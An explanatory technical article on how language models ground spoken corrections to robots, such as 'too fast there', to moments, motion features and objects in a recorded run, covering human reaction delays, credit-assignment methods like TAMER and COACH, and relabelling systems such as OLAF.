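# How a language model works out which moment, motion or object a spoken correction to a robot refers to

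## What must a robot work out when someone says "too fast there" or "not that one"?

A spoken correction tells a robot that it did something wrong or is doing something wrong now. Some corrections name a remedy ("tilt down a little bit"), and others only object ("not that one"). Researchers have built some systems that accept corrections while a robot arm is still moving and others that accept them once it has stopped. The remark lasts about a second, and the motion usually lasts much longer. Before the robot can change its motion or learn anything, the system has to connect the words to a part of that motion, a quality of it such as speed or height, or an object in the room. Roboticists call this step grounding. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply, now often does this.

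### The recording and the remark

A trajectory is the time-stamped record of one run. It contains the robot's positions and speeds, whether the gripper was open, and camera images if the robot has a camera. The amount of detail varies a good deal. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of waypoints for an arm that helps older people, each with a time, a position in space, a speed and a contact force. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a denser record. An arm carries a coffee cup for 21 time steps, and each step consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of the arm's hand, nine for its orientation, and seven fixed ones that locate the person, the laptop and the table. None of the resulting 399 numbers marks the moment when an onlooker would have objected.

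Suppose a robot arm carries a full mug past a glass to a tray. The run takes 12 seconds and the robot records 10 steps a second, so the trajectory has 120 rows. The arm reaches for the mug from 0 to 3 s, grasps it from 3 to 4 s, carries it from 4 to 9 s and places it on the tray from 9 to 12 s. The mug passes the glass between 6.0 and 7.0 s at 0.40 metres per second, and moves at 0.15 metres per second during the rest of the carry. At 8.2 s, a person watching starts to say "too fast there".

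A segment is any continuous stretch of the run, with a start time and an end time. The target segment is the one the person had in mind. The speech onset is the time when they begin to speak, here 8.2 s. By then the mug is 18 cm past the glass and moving slowly again.

### Why a language model stands in between

Earlier systems did not use an LLM. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) describes some that matched each correction to a list of meanings written by engineers, and these lists were brittle. An LLM can handle phrasings that nobody listed in advance, but the robot then learns from the LLM's interpretation of the correction instead of directly from the person's words.

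In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an LLM converts each correction into a movement label for training. A person sees an arm going the wrong way, stops it, and types something like "you should move to your left". The LLM receives the remark, the positions of the arm and the object, and a short list of small candidate movements, and it picks the movement that fits best. It does this once per correction, and the system relabels every step in the pre-intervention window, the last stretch before the stop, with that movement. Liu and colleagues assume that this window contains the mistake because people react a second or two late (*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats the timing itself as evidence). The system then retrains the robot's policy, the network that turns what the robot senses into its next action, on the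 relabelled record. The training data doesn't include the sentence itself, so if the LLM misinterprets "left", the policy learns the wrong movement.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, put the same substitution into an equation. Their system describes a driver's preferences by a set of weights θ, one for each feature of the driving, such as speed or distance to traffic cones. A complete model would need the probability that a person with given preferences utters a given sentence, and they judge that infeasible. They use a "proxy variable" instead: the LLM's estimate μ of how far the remark was meant to shift each weight. The system treats this estimate as a noisy reading of the true shift,

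μ ~ N(θ − θₜ, σ²),

where θₜ stands for the robot's current weights and the noise σ grows as the LLM's stated confidence falls. With low confidence, the driver's physical nudge of the steering wheel counts for more. That is a sensible safeguard, but the confidence comes from the LLM too. A model that misreads a remark and is sure of itself gets nearly full weight.

### Four unknowns

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to correct vision-language-action (VLA) policies, models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. The LLM converts "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into four entries: the vertical axis, the downward direction, the size "more", and a time window from 1.0 to 2.0 s. The person had to state that window, which people rarely do in everyday speech. With "too fast there", the LLM has to infer the time as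 well, along with three other things.

Finding the segment is called temporal grounding. The segment can be very short. Two of the corrections that Kwon and colleagues illustrate refer to segments of 0.5 and 0.2 s, and 0.2 s of the mug run is two rows out of 120. Researchers score a guess by its temporal overlap with the target segment (tIoU), which is the time the two segments share divided by the total time they cover together. If the person meant 6.0 to 7.0 s and a system picks the two seconds before speech onset, 6.2 to 8.2 s, the segments share 0.8 s and cover 2.2 s, so the overlap is 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

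The robot must also work out which aspect of the motion the remark concerns, such as speed, height, force, tilt or distance from something. In *QuickLAP*, the LLM writes a mask with a 1 for each feature the remark concerns and a 0 for the rest. "Slow down near schools" gets a 1 for speed, and Abi Nader and colleagues take the driver's silence about the lane and the route as acceptance of both. "Too fast there" names speed, but the person might not have objected to the same speed if there had been half a metre between the mug and the glass. In that case, they could be just as happy if the robot kept the mug farther from the glass.

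The remark may also depend on an object or a place. Deciding which object, place or aspect a correction refers to is called referential grounding, and the thing a word picks out is its referent. Robots often go for the wrong object. Kwon and colleagues ran two VLA policies on 90 simulated household tasks and sorted the instructions that failed. In about half, the policy had misread a relative description, for instance by taking "the middle bowl" to be the one in the middle of the camera image rather than the middle of the row on the table. In roughly another quarter, it went for the wrong object even though the instruction named the right one directly. Together these made up 72% of the failing instructions for each policy. One annotator did all the labelling, so the exact shares call for some caution, but on these figures "not that one" would fit far more often than "too fast". However well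 an LLM understands such a correction, it can pass on only what its output format can express. Kwon and colleagues' own corrections add a small push to the robot's movements, which cannot specify a different bowl.

Finally, the robot must work out the correction's scope, meaning how much of the present motion to change and in which future situations to apply the correction. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" An LLM adds the laptop to the things the robot should avoid, widens the entry to all electronics, and drops a feature about a bowl that it judges irrelevant. The widening is plausible, but the person mentioned only a laptop. The person also doesn't say how long the change should last. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that the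 same feedback can alter a single attempt or permanently change a policy, depending on when the system uses it.

An answer to one of these questions often narrows the others. If "there" means beside the glass, the trajectory gives the time. If the time is 6.0 to 7.0 s, the glass is the obvious object. But "Stay away!", one of the vague remarks that Abi Nader and colleagues discuss, could refer to a puddle, a cone or both if a driver's swerve avoided both, so the LLM can do little more than mark both as relevant with middling confidence. Credit assignment is the older reinforcement learning term for the general problem of deciding which earlier states and actions deserve the praise or blame in feedback.

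### Words that take their meaning from the situation

"There", "that" and "it" are what philosophers of language call indexicals, words whose referent changes from one occasion to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* distinguishes them from ambiguous words such as "bat", which has a small, fixed number of meanings. "That" has one fixed meaning but can refer to practically anything, so a listener has to look at the scene to resolve "that one" and can't just choose from a list of senses. Cui and colleagues built this difference into their controller by having an LLM rate how much each utterance depends on the surroundings, from 0 for "go left" to 1 for an instruction about a particular book and shelf. The controller then uses information about the scene in that proportion. "Too fast there" and "not that one" both belong near the top of that scale.

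Philosophers disagree about what in the situation fixes the referent. David Kaplan, whose theory set the terms of the debate, first held that the pointing gesture fixes it. He later held that the speaker's intention does, and that the gesture is only an outward sign of that intention. Howard Wettstein argued that the referent depends on the cues that a competent and attentive listener would reasonably take the speaker to be using. This difference matters in practice because no log file contains the speaker's intention, whereas Wettstein's cues are public, so an engineer can at least check whether the sensors recorded them. If the robot saved joint positions but no video, a pointing gesture can't be recovered.

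"There" is harder to interpret than "that" because even the kind of thing it refers to is unclear. Merriam-Webster's entry for *there* lists a place, a point or stage in a process, and a matter or respect, as in "there is where I disagree with you". So the person may be objecting to the speed beside the glass, at that moment, or in that part of the job. The mug passed the glass only once in the run that just ended, so the place and the moment coincide. But suppose someone moves the glass before the next run. If the robot learned a spot on the table, it will slow down where the glass used to be. If it learned a moment, it will slow down six seconds in, wherever the mug is.

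"Too fast" raises a different problem because it implies a limit without stating it. "Fast" is a gradable adjective, like "tall", so its standard depends on the comparison. A woman who is tall for a philosopher may not be tall for a basketball player. On the usual account, as Erlewine (2025) summarises it in *On the role of causation in sufficiency and excess*, "too" means that something exceeds the maximum for some purpose. Here the purpose might be to keep the drink in the mug, spare the glass or avoid startling the person, and each has its own maximum. Erlewine himself favours an account that starts from causation and derives much of the "exceeds a maximum" pattern from it. On either account, the person has not given a speed, so the system has to pick one. In Wang and colleagues' system, a plain "go slower" halves the speed. For the pass beside the glass, that gives 0.20 metres per second,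 which is still faster than the rest of the carry.

The two gaps need different fixes, and Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* that the field has confused them. Their example is "Move closer to the table" in a room with several tables. The command is ambiguous because it could mean any of the tables, and vague because "closer" has no sharp boundary. "Too fast there" is also both ambiguous and vague. (They count any expression with two or more interpretations as ambiguous, so their term includes the indexicals that philosophers treat separately.) They use "uncertainty" to mean a lack of knowledge, as when the robot can't see the toy car it should fetch. A better camera angle fixes that, but it doesn't settle how fast is too fast.

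### Grounding as a function

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, gave the link between words and behaviour a formal statement. They had 104 pairs of people play a game. One player steered a robot for eight seconds to collect coloured shapes. The other, who alone could see what each shape was worth, then wrote whatever feedback they liked. A learning program had to recover the values of the shapes from such messages. Write S for the set of possible states, A for the set of possible actions and u for the utterance. The grounding function is then

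G(u, S, A) → (S̃, Ã), with S̃ ⊆ S and Ã ⊆ A.

A function G returns the states and actions that the utterance is about. The program counts the features found there, such as the number of pink things or squares, and stores the counts in a vector **f**. It also scores the tone of the words as ζ, which is positive for praise and negative for criticism. It then looks for feature values **w** such that **f** · **w** comes close to ζ. If G returns the wrong subset of states and actions, the program attaches even clear criticism to the wrong features.

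Not every remark needs G. Sumers and colleagues distinguish three forms of feedback by what the program has to ground them to:

- Evaluative feedback ("Not a good move") refers to what the robot has just done, and **f** counts the features of the entire trajectory.
- Imperative feedback ("Top left would have been better") refers to what the robot should have done. This is the form that requires G, which has to search all the possible actions, since the better ones may appear nowhere in the recording.
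- Descriptive feedback ("I think Yellow is bad") refers to a feature directly, without singling out any state or action.

Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of the game's rounds, descriptive in 34% and imperative in 6%, with some rounds containing more than one form. Grounding was easy because a player had time to reach only one corner of the screen, so simple text matching for corners, colours and shapes was enough. Filling in what the teachers left out still improved the score. With live teachers, a "literal" learner that used only the stated sentiment scored 34.7% of the best possible total. A "pragmatic" learner, which treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise and assumed that unmentioned features did not matter, scored 42.8%. Human learners, who could also see their score, reached 44.3%.

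"Too fast there", the correction in the mug run, has something in common with all three forms of feedback. It criticises, like evaluative feedback, and names a feature, like descriptive feedback. It also singles out a subset, like imperative feedback, except that this subset is part of what the robot actually did. If a program treats the correction as purely evaluative, it spreads the blame over all 120 rows. Thirty of these are the reach, ten the grasp, forty the slow carrying, ten the fast pass beside the glass and thirty the placing. If each of the five has its own feature and the program starts with a neutral weight on each, slow carrying gets four times as much blame as the fast pass. To avoid that, G has to return the ten rows from 6.0 to 7.0 s, assuming those are the rows the person meant.

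### The candidate readings

They may not be. The words "too fast there", spoken from 8.2 s, allow at least these readings:

| What "there" picks out | Time in the run | Speed of the mug | Why that might be too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pass beside the glass | 6.0–7.0 s | 0.40 m/s | The mug could knock the glass over |
| The changes of speed around the glass | About 6.0 and 7.0 s | Between 0.15 and 0.40 m/s | A jolt spills the drink |
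| The point the mug has reached when the person speaks | About 8.2 s | 0.15 m/s | The tray is close |
| The whole carry | 4–9 s | 0.15 m/s, with one second at 0.40 | The mug is full |
| The reach or the grasp | 0–4 s | Mug still on the table | The gripper came in hard |

The last row is an unlikely reading of a remark made four seconds later, but the wording doesn't rule it out. Each row also leaves open what the robot should change. If the person meant the pass beside the glass, they might want the robot to move more slowly or to keep farther away. They might want that change for this glass, for anything breakable, or only when the mug is full. Tayal and colleagues describe a related problem with instructions, which can refer to a long skill ("make coffee"), a single subgoal or one motor command. Similarly, "too fast" could be about how the robot carries things in general or about one second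 of one run.

In a second run, three mugs stand on the table, and the person says "not that one". "That" could be the mug the gripper is heading for, the mug it already holds, or one it nudged a moment earlier. "One" stands for a noun nobody has said, probably "mug", but possibly "handle" or "place on the tray". The person also hasn't said which mug they do want. If the robot knows which mug is rejected, two remain. If it doesn't, there are six possible pairs of rejected and wanted mugs, and without the scene and the timing, the words give no reason to prefer any mug. The scope of the correction is unclear too. The person may mean that this mug is wrong for this drink, that the robot should never use it because it is cracked, or that the robot should leave every cracked mug alone.

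## How long after the fault do people speak, and what does the delay reveal?

The words "too fast there" leave several readings of the mug run open, so the next clue is when the person said them. People start speaking some time after a fault, unless they see it coming and speak first. They have to notice that something is off, judge whether it matters, decide to speak and find the words, and the arm keeps moving the whole time. In the mug run, the person started speaking at 8.2 s, when the mug was moving slowly near the tray, but "there" need not mean the mug's position at that moment.

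### Why people speak late, and sometimes early

Noticing is probably the quickest of these steps. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) review research that uses brain activity as feedback for a learning program. When a person sees an error, scalp electrodes typically record a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds later and a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Someone who starts to speak well over a second after an obvious fault has therefore probably spent most of the delay judging, deciding and preparing to speak.

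Judging takes longer when a fault builds up gradually. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a vehicle that drifts off its path while a supervisor waits until just before it hits a tree. They model the supervisor as someone who keeps a running total of recent errors and takes control when the total passes a personal tolerance α:

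Σ c(sᵢ, aᵢ) > α, summed over the last w steps.

The cost c is the supervisor's private judgement of how bad action aᵢ was in state sᵢ. An attentive person has a low α and steps in early, while a distracted person has a high α and reacts only to serious errors, or never.

Suppose each of the ten fast rows in the mug run adds one penalty point and the other rows add none. A person with a tolerance of 2.5 decides to object by 6.3 s, and a person with a tolerance of 8.5 by 6.9 s. Someone with a tolerance of 12 stays silent. The two who object mean the same second of motion, but they decide 0.6 s apart even if their reflexes are identical. Zhu and colleagues saw this kind of variation when they collected their own data in simulators. Sometimes the expert didn't react in time, sometimes they watched a slow mistake to see if the program would recover, and sometimes they took over too late to prevent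 a crash.

A person's tolerance can also change as they get to know a robot, though researchers disagree about whether it rises or falls. Zhu and colleagues assume that people wait longer as the robot improves, because they trust it to recover from small errors. But *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* cites an earlier experiment by the same Yale group in which people tended to step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. What people count as a fault changes too. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people train a virtual dog and rate its steps from −50 to 50. People who had seen the dog behave badly before gave one mediocre step an average of 9.8, while people who had already seen it take the same mediocre route twice gave it −18.3. A delay measured during someone's first hour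 with a robot may therefore not hold after they have spent more time with it.

People also react before a fault has fully happened. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), five people watched a robot make mistakes while a camera recorded their faces. On average, their expressions began to change 0.02 s before the coded start of the error. The standard deviation was 2.21 s, so the near-zero average mostly reflects early and late reactions cancelling out. The sample is tiny, and these reactions were facial, not spoken. But people also give spoken warnings early, such as when they say "careful" to someone carrying a full tray. When a robot gets such a warning, the words refer to a segment it hasn't recorded yet.

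### What researchers have measured

Reported delays depend heavily on what people were doing. MacGlashan and colleagues give a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 s between an event and a person's feedback in training sessions. Their own trainer held a game controller and had no task other than pressing its buttons.

At the other extreme, *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) covers people who encountered robot errors outside the laboratory. They reacted to 97.67% of the errors, but their average reaction time was 18.81 s (standard deviation 36.56 s). A standard deviation about twice the average suggests that a few very long waits pulled the average up, so a typical reaction may have come much sooner. The average includes reactions of every kind, even silent ones.

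The same study shows why it's hard to decide when the delay begins. In one session the robot dropped a coffee capsule on the floor, mimed putting it into the machine, closed the lid and brewed plain water. People reacted anew to each step. Someone who speaks up while the water is running could mean the water, in which case the delay is short, or the dropped capsule, in which case it is long. It's also unclear which words should mark the end of the delay. One person's "Oh no" grew into a remark about the dropped capsule, so the words closest to the fault carried the least information. Across the study, about two thirds of the 135 sentences that people spoke about errors added some detail about the error.

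Studies that time spoken reactions may not measure when speech starts. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) measures the delay from a robot's error to when the system detects it. For speech, the system detects the error once its software recognises that the person is reacting to one. The delay therefore includes some of the talking and the computer's processing, which both come after the person starts to speak.

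None of these studies reports how long people take to begin a spoken correction after a robot's fault, and few published measurements seem to exist. Liu and colleagues allow a second or two for human reaction, which is a reasonable guess for an attentive person, but they didn't measure it.

### From a delay to a segment

Even a rough estimate of the delay is useful if the system treats it as a range. The standard method comes from TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. In TAMER, a person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval with a button or a spoken "yes" or "no". The program learns to predict that signal and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone argued that credit assignment is much easier with an attentive trainer,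 because the feedback arrives soon after the behaviour it concerns. If the program acts once every few seconds, the feedback plainly belongs to the last action, but if it acts several times a second, the person can't respond to one action before the next begins.

For fast tasks, TAMER describes the delay by a probability density f. The area under f between two delays is the probability that the true delay lies between them. Suppose the feedback arrives at time t, and one step of the trajectory ran from time s to time e. If the fault happened at the end of that step, the delay was t − e. If it happened at the start, the delay was t − s, which is longer. The step's credit is the probability that the delay lay somewhere between the two:

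credit = ∫ f(τ) dτ, from τ = t − e to τ = t − s.

The steps of a trajectory follow one another without gaps, so their credits add up to 1 as long as the recording reaches back far enough. If the person gives several signals, each has its own set of credits. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the program adds up each step's credits across all the signals to get a single training label for that step. They also trace the idea to research on how quickly people respond in visual search tasks, which are quite different from talking to a robot.

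For the mug run, assume that the person's delay was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2 s. Then f equals 1 in that range and 0 elsewhere. Counting back from 8.2 s gives a stretch from 6.2 to 7.2 s. Each row in it lasts 0.1 s and gets a credit of 0.1, and the other rows get nothing. Eight of those ten rows belong to the fast pass beside the glass, so the fast pass gets 80% of the blame. The blamed stretch and the fast pass share 0.8 s and together cover 1.2 s, so the temporal overlap is 0.67. Other assumptions about the delay give very different answers:

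| Assumed delay, all values equally likely | Stretch blamed | Share of blame on the fast pass | Temporal overlap with the fast pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 s (the last second before speech) | 7.2–8.2 s | 0% | 0 |
| 0–2 s (the last two seconds) | 6.2–8.2 s | 40% | 0.36 |
| 0.2–0.8 s (typical of button presses) | 7.4–8.0 s | 0% | 0 |
| 0.28–4 s | 4.2–7.9 s | 27% | 0.27 |
| 1–2 s | 6.2–7.2 s | 80% | 0.67 |

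The range of delays for button presses is the most studied, but it doesn't cover any part of the fast pass. An engineer who used it for speech would teach the robot that carrying slowly near the tray was the mistake.

The range from 0.28 to 4 s comes from Deep TAMER, a later version that uses a deep neural network. Poole and Lee report that it learned an Atari bowling game well with this range but did far worse with a gamma distribution (a lopsided curve with a single hump) with parameters 2 and 0.28. If those numbers are the curve's shape and scale, it puts 87% of its weight on delays under one second, compared with 19% for the uniform range. In that game, a range that was too wide seems to have done less harm than one that was too short. A wide range always gives some of the credit to the right step, and the misplaced credit can average out over many rounds of feedback, though not when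 a person corrects a robot only once. Poole and Lee also note that the best choice of distribution remains largely unexplored.

A density over delays can't show how long the fault lasted. The window from 6.2 to 7.2 s is one second wide because the assumed delay has a spread of one second, and it matches the fast pass partly by luck. If the person had meant the jolt as the mug slowed down, say from 6.9 to 7.1 s, the same window would contain the whole jolt but have an overlap of only 0.2. The delay also depends on which part of the fault it is measured from. The person in the mug run spoke 1.2 s after the fast pass ended but 2.2 s after it began, and the second figure is outside the assumed range.

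The method can't handle warnings, because TAMER credits only steps that came before the feedback. If the person had said "watch the glass" at 5.5 s, half a second before the mug sped up, a delay of 1 to 2 s would point to the stretch from 3.5 to 4.5 s. Nothing was wrong during that stretch, when the arm was finishing its grasp and starting to carry the mug. To cover warnings, f would need some weight on negative delays, meaning steps the robot hasn't taken yet. That would make the answer less precise for ordinary complaints, unless the system first used the words to tell a warning from a complaint.

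### A fixed lag, or no assumed delay at all

COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), a learning method from MacGlashan and colleagues, handles the delay more simply. It counts back a fixed number of steps, d, from when the feedback arrives and credits the feedback to whatever the robot was doing then. The researchers tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and set d to 6. The resulting lag was 0.198 seconds, at the very short end of the range they describe.

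The method also gives a shrinking share of the credit to steps before the chosen one, using a fading memory of earlier actions known as an eligibility trace. For ordinary presses of +1 or −1, each earlier step counted 0.95 times as much as the one after it, so the credit halved about every 0.45 s. A separate +4 button used a factor of 0.9999, which hardly fades over a minute. The trainer could therefore choose how far back the praise should reach by choosing a button. People who correct a robot by voice have no such control, though they can say things like "the whole way".

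With these settings the TurtleBot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER, with delays spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 s, learned only the simpler ones. The comparison doesn't show that a fixed lag is better, because MacGlashan and colleagues blame TAMER's failures mainly on the way it turns feedback into predicted rewards, and because the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the method worked.

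In the mug run, a lag of 0.2 s points back to 8.0 s, when the mug was already moving slowly. If the credit faded at the same rate per second as on the TurtleBot, about a sixth of it would reach the fast pass. A fixed lag of 1.5 s would point to 6.7 s, during the fast pass. So the method can work for speech if someone picks the right lag. A wrong lag misplaces every correction in the same direction, so repetition reinforces the mistake.

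Zhu and colleagues compare many stretches of motion, so they don't have to choose a delay. Suppose one stretch made a person step in when their tolerance was α₁, and another passed without objection when their tolerance was α₂. The first stretch's total cost was above α₁ and the second's was no higher than α₂, so if α₁ is at least as high as α₂, the first stretch had the higher total cost. From many such pairs, the system learns a cost for each state and action. Slow carrying would appear in many mug runs that nobody minded, so its cost would fall, and more of the blame would shift to fast motion near the glass.

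The comparison requires some idea of how tolerant the person was each time. Zhu and colleagues ask for a rough rating after an intervention, but note that people can also give it after all the runs, since they usually know in hindsight how late they were. In simulated driving and walking tasks, the method led to fewer crashes than methods that ignore delay. However, it needs many runs, so it can't do much with the first correction of the day, such as "too fast there".

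### What the moment of stepping in reveals about the goal

If people step in when a motion stops making sense to them, the delay is evidence about what they wanted as well as a nuisance to correct for. Anjiabei Wang, Shuangge Wang and Tesca Fitzgerald tested this idea in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, using recordings of 120 people who each spent an hour supervising a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. The robot sometimes aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour, and people could take hold of the gripper and push it at any time. They made 3,585 physical corrections. The participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following preset paths.

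The researchers described each moment of the robot's motion by seven features:

- how well its direction matched the smooth path a person might expect
- how far its position was from that path
- how directly it was heading for the goal
- how steady its direction was
- how clearly the motion gave away its goal (its "legibility")
- how far it still had to go
- how efficient the path was

They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, to predict from these features when a person would correct the robot. For each moment, it gives the probability that a correction has already happened. The increase from one moment to the next is the probability that the correction happens between them.

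To infer a goal, the system runs this prediction backwards. For each possible goal g, it works out how likely a person who wanted g would have been to step in at the time t꜀ when they actually did, given the robot's planned path ξ. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for the goal. If all goals were equally likely beforehand,

P(g | t꜀, ξ) ∝ P(t꜀ | g, ξ).

If the arm is heading straight for the red hole and the person grabs the arm halfway, they probably didn't want the red hole. The researchers combined this inference with a second estimate, based on where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first pushed it.

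At the start of a correction, combining the timing with this spatial information gave a better estimate of the goal than either did alone. This held for corrections that came in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the planned motion. When the researchers also included the latest corrections, the combined estimate did worse than the spatial one. In those late corrections, the gripper was usually already close to the right hole, so the person's grasp was enough to show the goal. Timing also didn't help once the system had data on where the person let go of the gripper, because people mostly let go very near the goal.

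People in the experiment also seem to have watched how the arm was moving more than how far it had left to go. When the researchers removed a feature and retrained the model, its predictions usually got slightly worse or barely changed. But removing the remaining distance to the goal improved predictions for all but the latest corrections.

### Does approval fall steadily or peak first?

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), a follow-up by two of the researchers, looks at the motion before the push. They kept only corrections from the first 90% of the planned motion, so that there was enough motion to study before and after each one. That left 876 corrections, which suggests that most people in the original experiment had waited until the last tenth.

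Wang and Fitzgerald compared two accounts of how a person's opinion of the robot changes before they step in. In the "monotonic decrease" account, the value the person places on the robot's current state falls at every step until the intervention, as small deviations pile up. In the "peak-and-drop" account, that value rises while the robot seems to be doing well, peaks at some unknown moment and then falls until the person steps in. The researchers trained a separate network on each account and a third on the motion after the intervention. The third network learned to prefer each step of the person's correction to the step the robot had planned. They then tested how well each network's values helped to identify the goal and to predict the time left until the person stepped in.

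| What the network learned from | Error in inferring the goal (0 is perfect) | Average error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decrease before the push | 0.159 | 0.938 s |
| Peak and drop before the push | 0.239 | 1.109 s |
| The person's correction against the planned motion | 0.073 | 1.182 s |

The goal error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimated probabilities for the goal are from the correct ones. Steady decrease did better than peak and drop on both tests. Its lead is clear for predicting the intervention, but the 95% confidence intervals for the goal error overlap slightly. What people did after stepping in predicted the goal best but predicted when they would step in worst. A version that combined the values from steady decrease and from the correction did well on both tests.

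Both accounts also predicted the timing of an intervention less well when the researchers shuffled the values leading up to it, so the networks had picked up a trend and not just a low score. They worked about as well for people whose corrections they had not been trained on. It may therefore be possible to model timing without calibrating for each user, although all the participants came from one university community. Even with the correct goal supplied, the best network's predictions were off by almost a second on average, which is nearly as long as the whole one-second fast pass in the mug run.

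Both Yale studies concern pushes on the arm, and neither measured a delay from a marked fault. People usually push while the motion is still going wrong, and in both accounts V falls until they intervene. A spoken remark, however, can come after the trouble has passed. In the mug run, the speed had been back to normal for 1.2 s when the person spoke, so their opinion of the motion may already have been recovering. Neither account describes that pattern, and a model trained on pushes would probably look for the fault too close to when the person started speaking.

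Speaking is easier than pushing a robot's arm, which requires being within reach and daring to grab a moving machine. People may therefore object sooner and to smaller things when they can speak, though putting an objection into words takes time that a shove doesn't. A hand on the gripper also shows the robot a place and a direction, which made the timing redundant in the latest corrections. A voice provides neither, so the timing of speech could be more useful to a robot than the timing of pushes was in the Yale experiments.

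## How does an LLM tie a correction to part of a recorded run?

The delay before a person speaks can narrow a correction down to a second or two of the run, but the system still has to match the words to what the robot was doing. An LLM takes text as input, and in some systems images as well, so an engineer first has to decide how to write the run down. The format limits how the LLM can identify part of the run. It can give a time in seconds if the run is written as a table of times and positions, name a step if the run is a list of steps such as "reach" and "grasp", or pick out a line of code if the run is a program.

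### Three ways to write down a run

A table of numbers stays closest to what the robot recorded. The LLM doesn't have to read all 120 rows of the mug run, because it can write code to search them. In *Trajectory Adaptation using Large Language Models* (2025), the LLM responds to "Stop when you reach near the box" with code that finds the waypoint closest to the box. In *OVITA* (2025), the LLM writes code that edits the positions and speeds of numbered waypoints, so a person can ask for a path "slightly closer to the punching bag". Both systems change a motion the robot hasn't made yet, but the same kind of search works on a recording.

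For "too fast there", code that looks for speeds above 0.3 metres per second would return exactly 6.0 to 7.0 s. Code that looks for sudden changes of speed would return two moments, at about 6.0 and 7.0 s. Code that looks for the mug's closest approach to the glass would return a single row. Each is a reasonable translation of the remark, so the LLM interprets "there" when it decides what to search for, and the result looks equally precise whichever search it picks. An answer in seconds also fits only one run. If the robot takes half a second longer over the grasp next time, 6.0 to 7.0 s will cover only half of the fast pass. (Kwon and colleagues also use seconds, but in their system the person supplies them.)

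A list of named phases is much shorter and closer to how people talk. *REFLECT* (2023) summarises a run as text at two levels, one for the subgoals and one for the events along the way. An LLM finds the subgoal that failed, then looks through the events for the cause. In one example, the robot fails to pick up an egg. The LLM could infer from the subgoals only that the gripper was empty at the end, but the events also showed the cause, which was that the fridge was closed. When an LLM wrote the summary instead, it left out the fridge, and such summaries led to clearly worse explanations across the tests.

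*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023) uses a coarser division. When a person interrupts the robot, an LLM decides whether the remark concerns the plan (the steps and their order) or how the robot carries out one skill. If the plan is wrong, the system makes a new one.

Phases are too coarse for a correction like "too fast there". The carry lasts five seconds, but the robot takes only one second to pass the glass, which is the part that was too fast. An LLM that correctly answers "the carry" therefore gets a temporal overlap of only 0.2. It could do better if the list of phases had a separate entry for passing the glass, but someone would have had to expect the glass to matter.

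Some robots run a program that an LLM wrote, and such a run can leave an execution trace. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) says the trace can include each function the program called, the values that went in and came out, and camera images from before and after the call. In the paper's example, a robot tries to lift a moka pot by its handle and closes its fingers on empty air. The images show the miss, and the code shows that it happened because the grasp function aimed at the centre of the pot instead of the handle. A table of the fingers' positions alone would not show this cause.

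### OLAF: the LLM picks a movement, and a fixed rule picks the moment

OLAF, a system by Liu and colleagues, has an LLM relabel the part of a run just before the person intervenes, so that it fits their typed correction. OLAF describes the run to the LLM in numbers, but uses very few of them. The relabeled part is the last 15 steps, or about two seconds, before the person presses the stop button. OLAF treats everything earlier as fine.

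The LLM, GPT-4, receives the remark, a short description of the robot and the task, and the state at the moment the robot stopped. The state gives the position and angle of the arm's hand and of the objects as whole numbers, and whether the gripper is open. GPT-4 chooses among candidate movements, each along or around a single axis, such as 20 units forward or 20 units to the left.

In one example, the robot had to pick up a square nut by its handle, and the person typed "you should move backwards to aim at the handle first". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that the handle was to the left of the gripper, although the coordinates in the prompt put it to the right. It still picked the backward movement named in the correction.

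OLAF adds the chosen movement δ to whatever the robot did at each step in the window:

âₜ = aₜ + δ, for t = T − K, …, T − 1.

The new actions âₜ go into the training data alongside the original human demonstrations. Adding the chosen movement to the robot's action worked better than the alternatives Liu and colleagues tried on Square, a simulated task in which the arm fits a nut over a peg. The retrained policy succeeded in 59.0% of attempts, compared with 54.0% when the movement replaced the robot's action and 49.3% when GPT-4 wrote the new action itself instead of choosing from a list.

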